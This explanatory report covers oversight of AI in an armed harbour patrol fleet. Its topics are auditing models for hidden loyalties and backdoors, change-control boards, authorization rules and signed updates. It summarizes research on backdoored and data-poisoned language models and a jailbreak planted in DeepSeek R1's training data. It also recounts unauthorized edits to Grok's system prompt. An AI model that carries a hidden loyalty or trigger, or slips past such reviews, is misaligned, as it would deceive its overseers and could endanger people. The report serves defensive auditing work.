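Combining tests helps if they miss different disloyal models. Suppose 1 per cent of models are disloyal and each of three tests catches half of them. If the tests' failures are unrelated, only one disloyal model in eight passes all three, and a model that passes has about a 0.13 per cent chance of being disloyal. If the tests all miss the same models, that chance is about 0.5 per cent, the same as after one test. This would happen, for example, if all three tests asked about one admiral and the model was loyal to another.

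The catch rate here is the share of disloyal models that the whole audit finds. It can't exceed the chance that the testers' list includes the real beneficiary. If the list includes the beneficiary half the time and the testers then succeed 80 per cent of the time, the audit catches 40 per cent of disloyal models. Adding the right names to the list may do more good than asking more questions about the names already on it.

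### A procedure before release

Testers should start with the training data, where a crude loyalty is easiest to see. For the force's own retraining, they can run all the data through a monitor and have people read whatever it flags. For the supplier's original model, they may get only a description of the data. If so, they should record that as a gap.

Next, testers check the model's behaviour for every combination of possible beneficiary and situation. The beneficiaries should include hostile governments, the supplier, its executives and its home government, and senior officers and political leaders on the force's own side. Testers may be reluctant to list their own minister, but loyalty to someone in power is the kind most useful in a coup, so an outside office should be able to add names. The people who trained the model should not see the list.

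Each scenario needs matched controls, which are copies that differ only in the name. The patrol planner might get the same dispute over command six times, with a different admiral each time. If it keeps favouring one of them across many wordings, testers should find out why. The reason may be innocent, such as training data that included more about a famous admiral than about the other five. Scenarios should look like real work, because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

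A grid of 30 beneficiaries and 20 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, requires 12,000 conversations. If an AI judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, people have to read 600 false alarms. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search prohibitively expensive even for a moderately broad grid, so testers have to choose the most likely pairs of beneficiary and situation. This is easier for a patrol planner than for a general chatbot, because only a limited number of harbour decisions would be worth influencing.

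Testers with access to the weights then examine the model's internals, starting with whatever looked odd in the behaviour tests. They can use probes, or Kane and colleagues' method with examples of favouritism towards each of the most likely beneficiaries. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* also suggests checking whether the model gave a high probability to an action that would have helped a beneficiary, even if it chose a different one.

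Comparing the model with the previous version narrows the search. If engineers retrained the summarizing model to recognize a new class of ferry, its reports on ferries should change, but not its treatment of the admirals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after retraining, and inferred the subject of the new training much better this way than by questioning the model. The comparison can't reveal a loyalty that both versions share, so the oldest version in the chain needs the fullest audit.

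Finally, an independent second team repeats the work without seeing the first team's results. It should use different tools, because tools differ in what they miss. In AuditBench, the investigator with ordinary chat spotted a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but its habit of deferring to users in only 17. With summaries of Petri's conversations, the investigator spotted the concern for animals in 37 attempts and the deference in 41.

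Like AI code reviewers, the second team's tools should not come from the supplier of the model being tested, because the tools can have backdoors too. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, researchers put a backdoor into an AI safety filter using only 32 poisoned examples.

Planted faults can show how well the testers perform, as well as the code reviewers. If someone outside both teams occasionally submits a practice model with a known hidden loyalty, the share of these models that the testers detect can serve as the catch rate in the arithmetic above.

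### What a clean audit supports

After a clean audit, the testers can report which version they tested, what access they had, which beneficiaries and situations they covered, and their success rate on practice models. If 300 independent scenarios produced no disloyal act, they can be 95 per cent confident that the model would act disloyally in less than about 1 per cent of similar scenarios. The model could still have a hidden loyalty with a trigger they did not test.

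The claim also covers only the combination of weights and system prompt that the testers examined. Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, so changing the prompt can invalidate the claim even if the weights stay the same. Retraining also invalidates it, and the testers then have to repeat at least the comparison with the previous version.

An officer deciding whether to release a model should weigh the remaining doubt against what the model can do. A 0.9 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty may be acceptable in a model that drafts maintenance schedules, but in one that assigns armed boats it is a strong argument for having a person approve each plan, even if the audit went well.

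### How seriously to take the threat

All this evidence comes from small models with artificial loyalties. The largest model that Lamerton and Roger tested had 32 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Its loyalty was crude and appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own. No military case appears to be public. The nearest civilian example is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 it sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions, which the company said was unintended.

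The most serious warnings also concern systems that may not exist yet. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, is about advanced AI that helps someone seize power. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, including that the beneficiary can train the loyalty into the AI.

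There is little reason to think larger models are safer, however. The loyalty took hold equally well at all three sizes, and Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. The loyalty was also crude. A better-funded attacker could probably make one that is harder to find, but a military audit could also be far more thorough than 30 answers per test. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because the tests so far would miss many of them.

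Backdoors are already a practical problem. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and let users bypass its safety limits. For now, a force should probably put most of its testing effort into backdoors and bias, and reserve the full loyalty grid for the few language models whose output can move weapons or shape what commanders believe. Computing time is a poor reason to skip the internal checks on those models, since Kane and colleagues' experiments on the seven AuditBench models took about 72 hours on a single high-end chip.

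## Reviewing a proposed change

A model, a new threshold or a corrected chart is only a proposal until someone decides that the boats should use it, even if it has passed every test. In military programs, a change-control board, often called a "configuration control board", usually makes this decision.

### How a board works

The Pentagon's handbook on configuration management, MIL-HDBK-61, last revised in 2020, sets out the usual procedure for reviewing a proposed change. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers much of the same material in its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, now in its fifth revision.

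The board starts from the baseline, which for the harbour fleet lists the version and hash of every component. Anyone who wants to alter a component submits a change request that includes the new file, the reason for the change, the machines that would receive it and a way to reverse it. The board can't approve a request that states only a purpose, such as "improve detection at dusk".

Other people then carry out an impact analysis. They find out what else depends on the component, try the change on separate test machines and estimate its effects. NIST asks for an analysis of security and privacy, but lowering an identification threshold might affect neither. A board for weapons software should therefore require a separate estimate of the effect on the use of force.

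The board can approve the request, refuse it, ask for more evidence or attach conditions, such as a week's trial on one boat. Its approval should cover a single hash, so that any later change to the file needs a new approval. The record includes the request, the analysis, each member's position and the reasons. The Pentagon's September 2026 software instruction also requires programs to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets that they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk. If one of those models later turned out to have a backdoor, staff could use these records to find the changes it had written.

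Auditors should check changes in both directions. Tracing ten approved requests to the software shows whether engineers built what the board approved. Looking for the approvals behind ten differences between two successive baselines is more revealing, because it can expose changes that never reached the board.

### Who sits on the board

Under the handbook, the program manager normally chairs the board and makes the decision, while the other members advise. This works when the main risks are cost and delay. For weapons software, this arrangement would let the person responsible for the schedule overrule the lawyer, so each member needs a veto within their own field.

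| Member | Main question | What the member can veto |
|---|---|---|
| Operator from the command that uses the system | Will crews understand the new behaviour and be able to stop it? | A change that crews have not trained for |
| Engineer | What else depends on this component? | A change with no tested way to reverse it |
| Tester | Do the tests cover what could go wrong? | Release before the tests are complete |
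| Lawyer | Is the use still lawful, and does the last legal review still apply? | A change that is unlawful or needs a new review |
| Security officer | Who made this file, and from what? | A file with gaps in its provenance record |
| Civilian representative, from outside the program | Does this move a limit that the government set? | Any decision to settle such a change at board level |

A veto stops the change at the board, but the chair should be able to appeal in writing to the next higher approver. Otherwise one member could block an urgent correction. If a member is absent, a qualified deputy has to attend, and silence shouldn't count as consent.

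The supplier's engineers should answer questions and then leave before the decision. The Pentagon has a similar rule for the working group that advises on autonomous weapons, whose members must be federal employees or service members on active duty. That group has four seats for the Joint Staff but none for a combatant command, so it is not a good model for the operator's seat.

### Sorting changes by effect

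The board's six members cannot study every change, so they need a way to choose which ones to examine closely. File type and size are poor guides. Lowering a threshold from 0.95 to 0.92 alters one digit but can affect what the boats shoot at, while redesigning a maintenance screen may take 10,000 lines of code and have no such effect.

The handbook's division of changes into major and minor is better because it is based on whether a change affects things like performance, safety or cost. But if the designers made a threshold adjustable, moving it may not count as a change to the product. Classes based on the use of force avoid this problem.

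| Class | What the change could do | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing to what the boats detect, report or fire at | Two engineers, with the board checking a sample afterwards |
| Indirect | Alter what people see or where the boats go | The board |
| Direct | Alter when or how often the boats fire, within existing limits | The fleet commander, after the board agrees |
| Limit | Move a limit reserved to civilian authority, such as removing the operator or adding a new country's forces | Civilian authority, after the board and the fleet commander agree |

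The requester proposes a class for the change, and the tester and operator confirm it. Any board member can move a change to a stricter class, but only the full board can move it to a looser one. If nobody knows what a change will do, it counts as direct until tests show otherwise. A commander on the scene can tighten a rule without waiting, as long as the board is told.

Suppose the first request moves a sandbank 40 metres on the boats' chart. The change is neutral if only the navigation program reads the chart. But the rules file lets the boats fire inside the buoy line, and the targeting program may take that line from the same chart. If so, correcting a buoy's position would change where the boats can fire, which makes it a direct change. The engineer has to list every program that reads the chart before anyone can choose a class.

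The second request is a direct change that lowers the identification threshold from 0.95 to 0.92. In invented test results, the model now recognizes 46 of 50 hostile craft instead of 45, but the false-identification rate rises from 0.5 to 1.2 per cent. If nothing else stopped an engagement, the boats would wrongly fire on about 11 of 950 harmless vessels each fortnight instead of five. The fleet commander would have to decide whether stopping one more attacker is worth endangering almost seven more harmless vessels, and it probably isn't.

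In the third request, the supplier wants to add a sentence to the system prompt of the model that summarizes sensor reports, telling it to leave out vessels already identified as harmless. The duty officer would get shorter reports but could no longer spot an attacker that the camera model had wrongly cleared. The change is at least indirect, and it is direct if operators rely on the summaries when deciding whether to veto a shot. Testers can run 500 old reports through both prompts and list every vessel missing from the new summaries.

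The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It does not define the phrase, so a supplier could easily regard a one-sentence prompt edit as immaterial and not think to ask for approval. The contract should say that every prompt edit counts as a material modification.

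The last request is for a retrained camera model. Engineers have added 3,000 photographs of a new ferry to the training data so that the boats stop misidentifying it as an attack craft. This is a direct change, because retraining can shift the score of any vessel. The requester may still call it a safety fix and propose a looser class, since the aim is to fire on fewer vessels. If the new photographs also trained the model to classify a neutral neighbour's cutters as hostile, the request would be a limit change.

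### When a change needs wider review

Some changes need review from outside the program and its commanders. In the United States, the main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The department did not revise it in 2025. The President ordered an update, due by about 3 September 2026, but no new text appears to be public, so the January 2023 version still seems to apply.

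The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

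A modified weapon must go through both approvals again if it differs so substantially from the approved version that the earlier review no longer covers it. The differences that count are in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The directive doesn't define "substantially". The service that owns the weapon first judges whether it needs a new review, and the working group advises on that question only if asked. DefenseScoop (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon interprets "substantially". Congress should know more, since it now requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of these weapons until the end of 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service.

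The exemptions matter more for software settings. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Suppose the armed drones that search for vehicles work this way, and somebody changes one line in a configuration file so that the operator vetoes the software's choices instead of approving each target. The drones are now autonomous weapons and need the approval of three of the most senior officials in the Pentagon.

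The harbour boats already work by veto, but they may come under another exemption, for operator-supervised weapons that defend an installation with people in it against sudden or massed attacks. This exemption covers only "materiel targets", which may not include an attack craft with a crew aboard. The boats would clearly lose the exemption if somebody removed the veto or sent them to search for targets along the coast. The directive makes combatant commanders responsible for preventing unapproved modifications of this kind, which they can do only if the board tells them what is changing.

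Different rules determine when a change needs legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention modifications, but a 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross applies it to weapons modified after passing a review. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews for the "modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and does not specify that the modification must be substantial.

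Reviewing every new version from the beginning would be impractical. A lawyer could instead list the facts that the first review relied on, such as the measured error rates, the target classes, the area and the operator's role, and review the weapon again if a change alters any of them. This also helps with retraining, which may change the error rates even when the written rule and the weapon's purpose stay the same.

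The directive doesn't cover the summarizing model, because it isn't a weapon. The House draft of the annual defence bill would require guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). The Senate committee's draft would write the directive's existing review process into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate), is closer to the scheme of classes above. It would require a commander's independent review before a weapon's targets or geographic scope materially expand.

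### Why a small retraining needs broad tests

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so engineers who adjust them for one kind of vessel may change its answers about others. Take a toy model with two weights, which scores a vessel's resemblance to an attack craft from its speed and how low its hull sits, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 0.6 × speed + 0.4 × low hull

Anything that scores 0.70 or more counts as an attack craft. A police launch with a speed of 0.9 and a hull value of 0.5 scores 0.74, so it is wrongly classified as one. Engineers retrain the model on data that contains no attack craft, which lowers the weight on speed to 0.5 and the launch's score to 0.65. But the score of a real attack craft with the same speed and a hull value of 0.6 also drops, from 0.78 to 0.69, so the boats will ignore it.

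In a model with millions of weights, a change can have side effects much further from its purpose. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions. A camera model can't give malicious advice, but its weights are also shared across tasks, so retraining it for one task could affect how it performs others.

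Regression tests check that the new version can still do what the previous one could. They need to cover every vessel type, light condition and sea state in the original tests, and testers should report results for each group separately, because a model can improve overall while getting worse on one group. For example, a new model might get 9,650 of 10,000 photographs right, up from 9,600 for the old one, but recognize only nine of the 20 photographs of hospital ships in the set, down from 19. Testers should also list every photograph that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

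Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing of any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The Congressional Research Service interprets this as covering changes that result from machine learning. The directive particularly emphasises new "operating states" and changes in how a system can move between them. Retraining a recogniser may leave the boats with the same states (patrol, track, warn and fire) but make them go from tracking to firing far more often, which testers would miss if they looked only for new states.

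U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require retesting after "any significant software update or change in operational environment". The Pentagon's operational test office would do this work. The Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The Pentagon is trying to reduce repeat safety reviews of counter-drone weapons. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces a release on a September 2026 memo. Under the memo, once a safety review has covered a system in a particular configuration and use, the services may review it again only if a material change has introduced a new danger. This is reasonable for identical equipment, but nobody knows whether retraining has introduced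 a new danger until someone tests the system, so a board should treat new weights as a new configuration.

### How boards fail

The simplest failure is a change that never reaches the board. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI edited the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on the social network X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that the edit was unauthorized and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes.

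xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees could not edit them without review, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock. All this comes from the company's own account, which did not name the person. Still, it shows that a rule requiring review is weak if the computer accepts the edit anyway. Users noticed within hours because the replies were public and bizarre. A prompt that quietly left one class of vessel out of reports to a few duty officers could have lasted much longer.

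Two months later, Grok praised Hitler in public replies. This time xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had been active for 16 hours. Locking the prompt is therefore not enough if other software can add to the text the model receives. Auditors can detect such a bypass by finding a difference between the approved text and the text in use that no change request explains. They should save the complete text as the model receives it, and look for edits made at odd hours or by an account that both wrote and released the change.

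Approval by habit is harder to prove because the paperwork is complete. Auditors might find that a board approved all 300 of last year's requests, usually within minutes, whether they fixed a typing error or introduced a new model. Identical comments on unrelated requests are another sign. The rules can encourage this habit. Under the counter-drone memo, anyone who rejects a request must attach a signed explanation and send it to a joint task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If approvals need no explanation, a busy reviewer has an incentive to approve, so boards should require reasons for approvals as well as rejections.

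A requester can also split a large change into small ones. If five successive edits to a threshold each raise false identifications by a quarter, no single edit looks alarming, but together they triple the rate (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05). The record will contain repeated requests to change the same field, often from the same person, each comparing the new value only with the previous one. Reviewers can catch this by comparing every proposal with the version that last passed a full review. Directive 3000.09 supports this approach because it compares a modified weapon with what the senior officials approved, not with the previous release.

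Some programs send code changes to the board but let technicians edit settings and prompts as routine maintenance. Then either the baselines will differ in many places where the board has no matching request, or the record will contain hundreds of neutral changes to files that control targeting. Auditors can pick 20 of these changes and ask a tester to work out what each one did.

A review board's lack of expertise is visible in its attendance records and impact analyses. The lawyer may have sent a junior deputy to eight meetings out of ten, or the impact analysis for a retrained model may cover only storage space and installation time. Sometimes the person requesting the change wrote the analysis because nobody else understood the model. A board with such a gap should record it and borrow a specialist from another program before deciding.

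## Authority to operate and continuous authorization

After the change-control board approves a retrained camera model, the boats still need an authority to operate, which is permission to run the model on a military network. The official who grants it, called the authorizing official, follows the seven-step procedure in the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022).

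| Step | What happens | In the harbour fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Staff assign roles, and the official decides where the system begins and ends | The system takes in the boats, the shore station and the radio link |
| Categorize | Staff judge how bad it would be to lose confidentiality, integrity or availability | False commands could kill people, so integrity gets the highest rating |
| Select | Staff choose security controls from NIST's catalogue | Encrypted radio, and a separate account for each technician |
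| Implement | Engineers install the controls and document them | The boats reject unencrypted commands |
| Assess | An assessor tests the controls | The assessor tries to steer a boat from a departed technician's account |
| Authorize | The official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The boats may operate if engineers replace an old radio within 90 days |
| Monitor | Staff watch for changes, and the official reconsiders if the risk changes | A newly found flaw in the radio software reopens the question |

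The decision package has four parts. The security plan describes the system and its controls, and the assessment report records how well the controls work. Plans of action and milestones list the known weaknesses, with dates for fixing them. The authorizing official uses the decision document to grant authority to operate, grant it with conditions, allow testing only, or refuse.

A first authorization takes six months to three years and sometimes adds more than $1.5 million in costs per system, according to a working group of the Advanced Technology Academic Research Center cited by FedTech (2025). In 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, spoke of "months or years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Both estimates come from people who were arguing for a faster process, and neither is an audited average.

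### Why the official is a gatekeeper

Every Pentagon system, including weapons, needs a valid authorization before it begins operating. The official who grants it formally only accepts a risk, but without it a program manager who has the money, a signed contract and the board's approval still can't field anything. The official must work for the government, can't delegate the decision, and may downgrade or revoke an authorization at any time. An official who wanted to stop an update for bad reasons could delay it by months without refusing it, just by asking for another assessment.

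The head of each service, agency and combatant command appoints an official for every system that operates within it or on its behalf. The acquisition laws give a combatant commander no clear say over updates, but appointing this official may give the commander some control over them. However, a senior risk committee can accept a risk for the whole department, after which the receiving organization "may not refuse to deploy the system".

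### Approving the process instead of each release

Under continuous authorization, the official approves the way a team makes software and lets the team decide when to release it, much as a food hygiene inspection covers the kitchen and not each meal. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, received the first such authorization in April 2018, according to Rise8's *cATO Playbook* (2023). Rise8 is a software company whose founder, Bryon Kroger, coined the term.

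The Pentagon set common conditions in a February 2022 memo. A program must first hold an ordinary authorization and have reached the monitoring step, as MeriTalk explains. It must then demonstrate three abilities.

1. **Continuous monitoring.** Staff must be able to see at any moment whether the security controls still work. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) expects dashboards for decisions about risk and alerts for a rapid response.
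2. **Active cyber defence.** The program must be able to fend off an attack while it is happening, according to Federal News Network.
3. **A secure software supply chain.** The team has to build its software on an approved platform and pipeline, a pipeline being the series of largely automated steps that build, test and release software. The Department of Defense (2022) wanted this to prevent human error, interference by suppliers and unintended code. It also helps the team produce a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product.

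The team sends its evidence to the Department of Defense's chief information officer for review. In the Army, the service's own chief information officer grants permission. Under the department's *cATO Evaluation Criteria*, reviewers assess the team's processes, its skills and its use of an authorized platform. The team may then release new parts of the system whenever those parts meet the agreed limits on risk.

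If every release had to wait even six months for an official's decision, the harbour fleet would get two updates a year. With continuous authorization it could get one a week, and the official would not approve any of the year's 52 updates individually.

The permission has no fixed end date and lasts as long as the program maintains the required security in real time, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD Releases New Continuous ATO Initiative for Active Cybersecurity*. If 30 boats stopped sending security logs and nobody could explain why, the official could withdraw the permission. Each later update would then need its own decision until the team had fixed the fault. Withdrawal would not remove the software already on the boats, so the official should also decide whether the boats keep running it, return to an earlier version or stay in port.

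In *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage* (2026), Kroger complains that most people treat continuous authorization as a certificate when it ought to be a daily practice. He also thinks officials block improvements by demanding perfection. If the software in service has 100 vulnerabilities and a new build has 90, he argues, the new build is safer. This is often right, but it depends on which vulnerabilities each build has. A build that fixed 11 trivial flaws and added one that let a stranger steer the boats would also have 90. Kroger's company also has a commercial interest in faster delivery, though that doesn't make his complaint wrong.

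### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which was to replace occasional assessments with continuous, automated ones. The department said in a statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) that the existing framework relied too much on "static checklists". ExecutiveGov lists the construct's five phases as design, build, test, onboard and operations. A July 2026 list of policies from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) still includes the older framework. Kroger thinks the construct acknowledges what that framework required all along, and that the construct's success depends on people doing the work.

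The other main effort of 2025, Software Fast Track, uses AI tools to speed up the approval of software for Department of Defense networks. In a memo that year, the department's chief information officer gave two reasons for reform: authorization often delayed urgently needed software, and the department knew too little about its suppliers' security. Checking suppliers more closely would normally slow approval, so achieving both faster approval and better security checks depends heavily on how good the tools are.

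The Department of War's September 2026 software instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software*, extends continuous authorization. It requires each part of the department to authorize, monitor and protect its pipelines as critical infrastructure. This is sensible, because anyone who can edit an approved pipeline could lower the pass mark for every later release. The instruction also treats security scans and tests as "continuous activities, not final gates", and directs authorizing officials to accept standard evidence from other programs instead of repeating the assessment.

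Some of the instruction's rules are specific to AI. An AI tool that helps write the department's own software needs formal cybersecurity approval, and its supplier must guarantee by contract not to train outside models on government data. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that staff may not put non-public code into unapproved AI services. For each AI capability a force uses, the responsible part of the department must set measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring them. This last rule concerns how a model behaves, but the instruction does not make the authorizing official responsible for it or name anyone else who must sign.

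In July 2026 the department suspended a rule that would have required many contractors to obtain a cybersecurity certification from November, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. The department said the cost was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors must still assess themselves, and the government still makes selected assessments, but a program that needs to show its supply chain is secure will have less independent evidence.

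The UK Ministry of Defence has gone further than the United States in removing outside approval. In 2023 it began to replace accreditation, in which a separate security official signed off a system, with an approach called Secure by Design. The senior person responsible for a program now owns its cyber risk for as long as the system is in service, and the delivery team continually assesses its own security. The senior person knows what the system is for, which an outside security official may not, but also answers for the schedule, and no outsider has to approve the system. For software that controls weapons, the American arrangement, which requires a separate official's approval, seems safer, provided that the official has time to review the system.

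### A model that passes every security check

Neither country's approach checks whether an update has changed what an automated force will attack, which is the most important question for such a force. Suppose engineers retrain the camera model to recognize a new ferry, and as a side effect it now scores a neighbouring country's coastguard cutters above 0.95 as attack craft. The boats may then fire on the cutters even though every control is working as designed. Nobody has leaked the weights, so confidentiality is intact. The file on the boats has the same hash as the file the trainers produced, which satisfies integrity. The boats start normally and stay in contact, which satisfies availability. The scans find no vulnerable code, and the dashboards show no intruder.

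The official may not have been careless. The 2022 instruction defines cybersecurity risk as the probability of certain losses "as a result of a cyber-attack or breach", and there was no attack. If a saboteur had mislabelled the cutters in the training data, the harm would have fallen within the definition, but the model could still have passed the same checks.

A retrained model might not reach the authorizing official. Under the instruction, components below the level of a whole system need only an assessment, not their own authority to operate. A "significant" modification restarts the full procedure, but the instruction leaves the meaning of that word to guidance on a website that requires a government-approved login. If a program treats new weights as a routine component update, the existing authorization continues, and most retrained models may be deployed this way under continuous authorization.

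### Should the decision cover behaviour?

One remedy is to widen the decision so that the official must also accept how the software behaves and what it is for. The official already has the necessary powers, including the power to revoke permission at any time. The present rules partly support this broader role. They instruct officials to weigh the risk to individuals and to the nation, and recommend appointing them from the organizations that own the mission, not just from information technology offices. The 2026 instruction requires evidence for authorization decisions to address software safety, especially in mission-critical systems.

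Security officials' required training covers risk management, and few of them could judge whether 300 metres is a reasonable distance from civilian vessels. They may object that they lack the competence, but they could rely on testers and lawyers, just as they rely on an assessor to test radio encryption. They would still need to know enough to recognize an inadequate answer.

The objection about mandate is more serious because Congress and the Secretary did not give these officials a say over whom the force may fight. If an official could refuse an update because its purpose seemed unlawful, a security office could block a lawful operation because it misread the law. A plotter would also gain more by taking control of that one office.

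Requiring two signatures would probably be better. An official answerable to the operating command would sign a certificate of behaviour after the board's testers and lawyer had finished their review. The certificate would list the model's hash, its measured error rates, the permitted targets, the area and the mission. The security official would check only that a valid certificate existed for that hash, and would refuse authorization without one, so neither official would have to judge the other's subject.

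Continuous authorization could still work with this arrangement. A team could keep releasing changes that the board classes as neutral, but each new set of weights would need a new certificate. The certificate should also lapse if the force gives the boats a different mission, because the same software that keeps smugglers out of a harbour could blockade the country's own parliament from the river, and testing the camera model would not reveal the difference.

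A second signature would take time, and each official might assume that the other had caught any problem. The officials could reduce that risk by each listing what they did not examine. For example, if neither had looked at how the camera model and the target library work together, that omission would appear on both lists.

### How authorization fails

Reciprocity, in which one official accepts another's assessment, saves much repeated work but can also spread a bad decision. Suppose ten commands want the same software, and each command's official has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw in it. If all ten review the software, two on average will approve it, but at least one of the others will almost certainly find the flaw and can warn them. If nine accept the first official's decision without their own review, there is a 20 per cent chance that all ten commands will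 run the flawed software with nobody to warn them.

The Department of Defense intends organizations to do more than simply accept each other's authorizations. Its playbook tells them to share their authorization packages with the owners of connected systems, according to Industrial Cyber's *DoD CIO debuts cybersecurity reciprocity playbook to streamline system authorizations*. Yet an earlier department memo found that organizations "frequently do not evaluate the body of evidence" behind another's decision. The problem raised in the memo was that they repeat the work instead, but under pressure to accept existing results they could just as easily approve a package unread. Auditors can check for this by asking the receiving official to name one weakness listed in the package.

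Reciprocity also suits some kinds of evidence better than others. Encryption that works in one harbour should work in the next, but a model's error rate depends on local traffic, so a certificate of the model's behaviour should require new tests wherever the traffic differs.

Automated evidence is useful only if someone reads it. If each weekly release produces 400 test results, the official receives 20,800 a year and will mostly check whether the dashboard is green, which it may be because a test has stopped running. A check that has reported no failures in a year may not be working, and staff can test it on a file that should fail. Kroger calls scans "the easy part" and wants programs to pay for engineers who examine the evidence as it comes in. The 2026 instruction also keeps periodic, independent government security tests to check the findings of the automated ones.

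Waivers let software skip some or all of the procedure. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the Pentagon, proposed an "off-ramp" from the authorization decision for some urgent capabilities, along with a core set of minimum controls suited to where they are used. The 2026 instruction lets organizations apply for exceptions to its rules, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy makes waivers easier to get. Some waivers are justified, since a unit under drone attack, for example, can't wait six months for a jammer.

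A temporary waiver is easy to forget once the software works. Auditors may find that nine of a fleet's 12 waivers have expired while the software is still running, or that a plan of action has listed the same unfixed weakness for three years with a new deadline each time. Each waiver should name the person who granted it and the checks it skipped, and the permission should end on its expiry date unless somebody signs again. A waiver of the security checks should also leave the requirement for a certificate of behaviour in force, because even when a jammer is urgently needed on the network, someone still has to check what it will jam.

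## Signing and delivering updates

After the board and the authorizing official approve a retrained camera model, each boat uses a signature to tell the approved file from any other. The signature is a number, sent with the file, that only someone with a secret key could have calculated.

### How a signature works

The office that releases updates keeps a private key secret and puts the matching public key in every boat. To sign a file, the office's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. The boat computes the hash of the file it received, uses the public key to recover the original hash from the signature, and installs the file only if the two hashes match.

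RSA, a widely used signature method, also works with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4.

Signing: 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, so the signature is 16.

Checking: 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, so the hash matches.

If somebody alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4 and the boat rejects the file. Anyone can work out this private key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time on today's computers.

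A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since someone able to use the private key signed it. If the office guards the key well, the signature also proves who released the file. It does not prove that the right people approved the model, that its use is lawful or that it is safe, since a model that labels hospital ships as attack craft can still have a valid signature.

Even if a signing key is well guarded, an intruder may be able to use it without stealing it. In August 2008 an intruder at Red Hat, which distributes the Linux operating system, got the company's signing system to sign malicious software. Red Hat believed that nobody had stolen the key, because it was in special hardware. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) treats such misuse as equivalent to theft, since a device can't distinguish between the resulting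 signatures.

### SolarWinds

Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service got malicious code signed without obtaining the signing key. It targeted SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program monitors computer networks. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), the intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019. From February 2020, they added a backdoor to a file that SolarWinds distributed in Orion updates between late March and early June. According to CISA, the U.S. cybersecurity agency, the company signed the malicious file with its genuine certificate.

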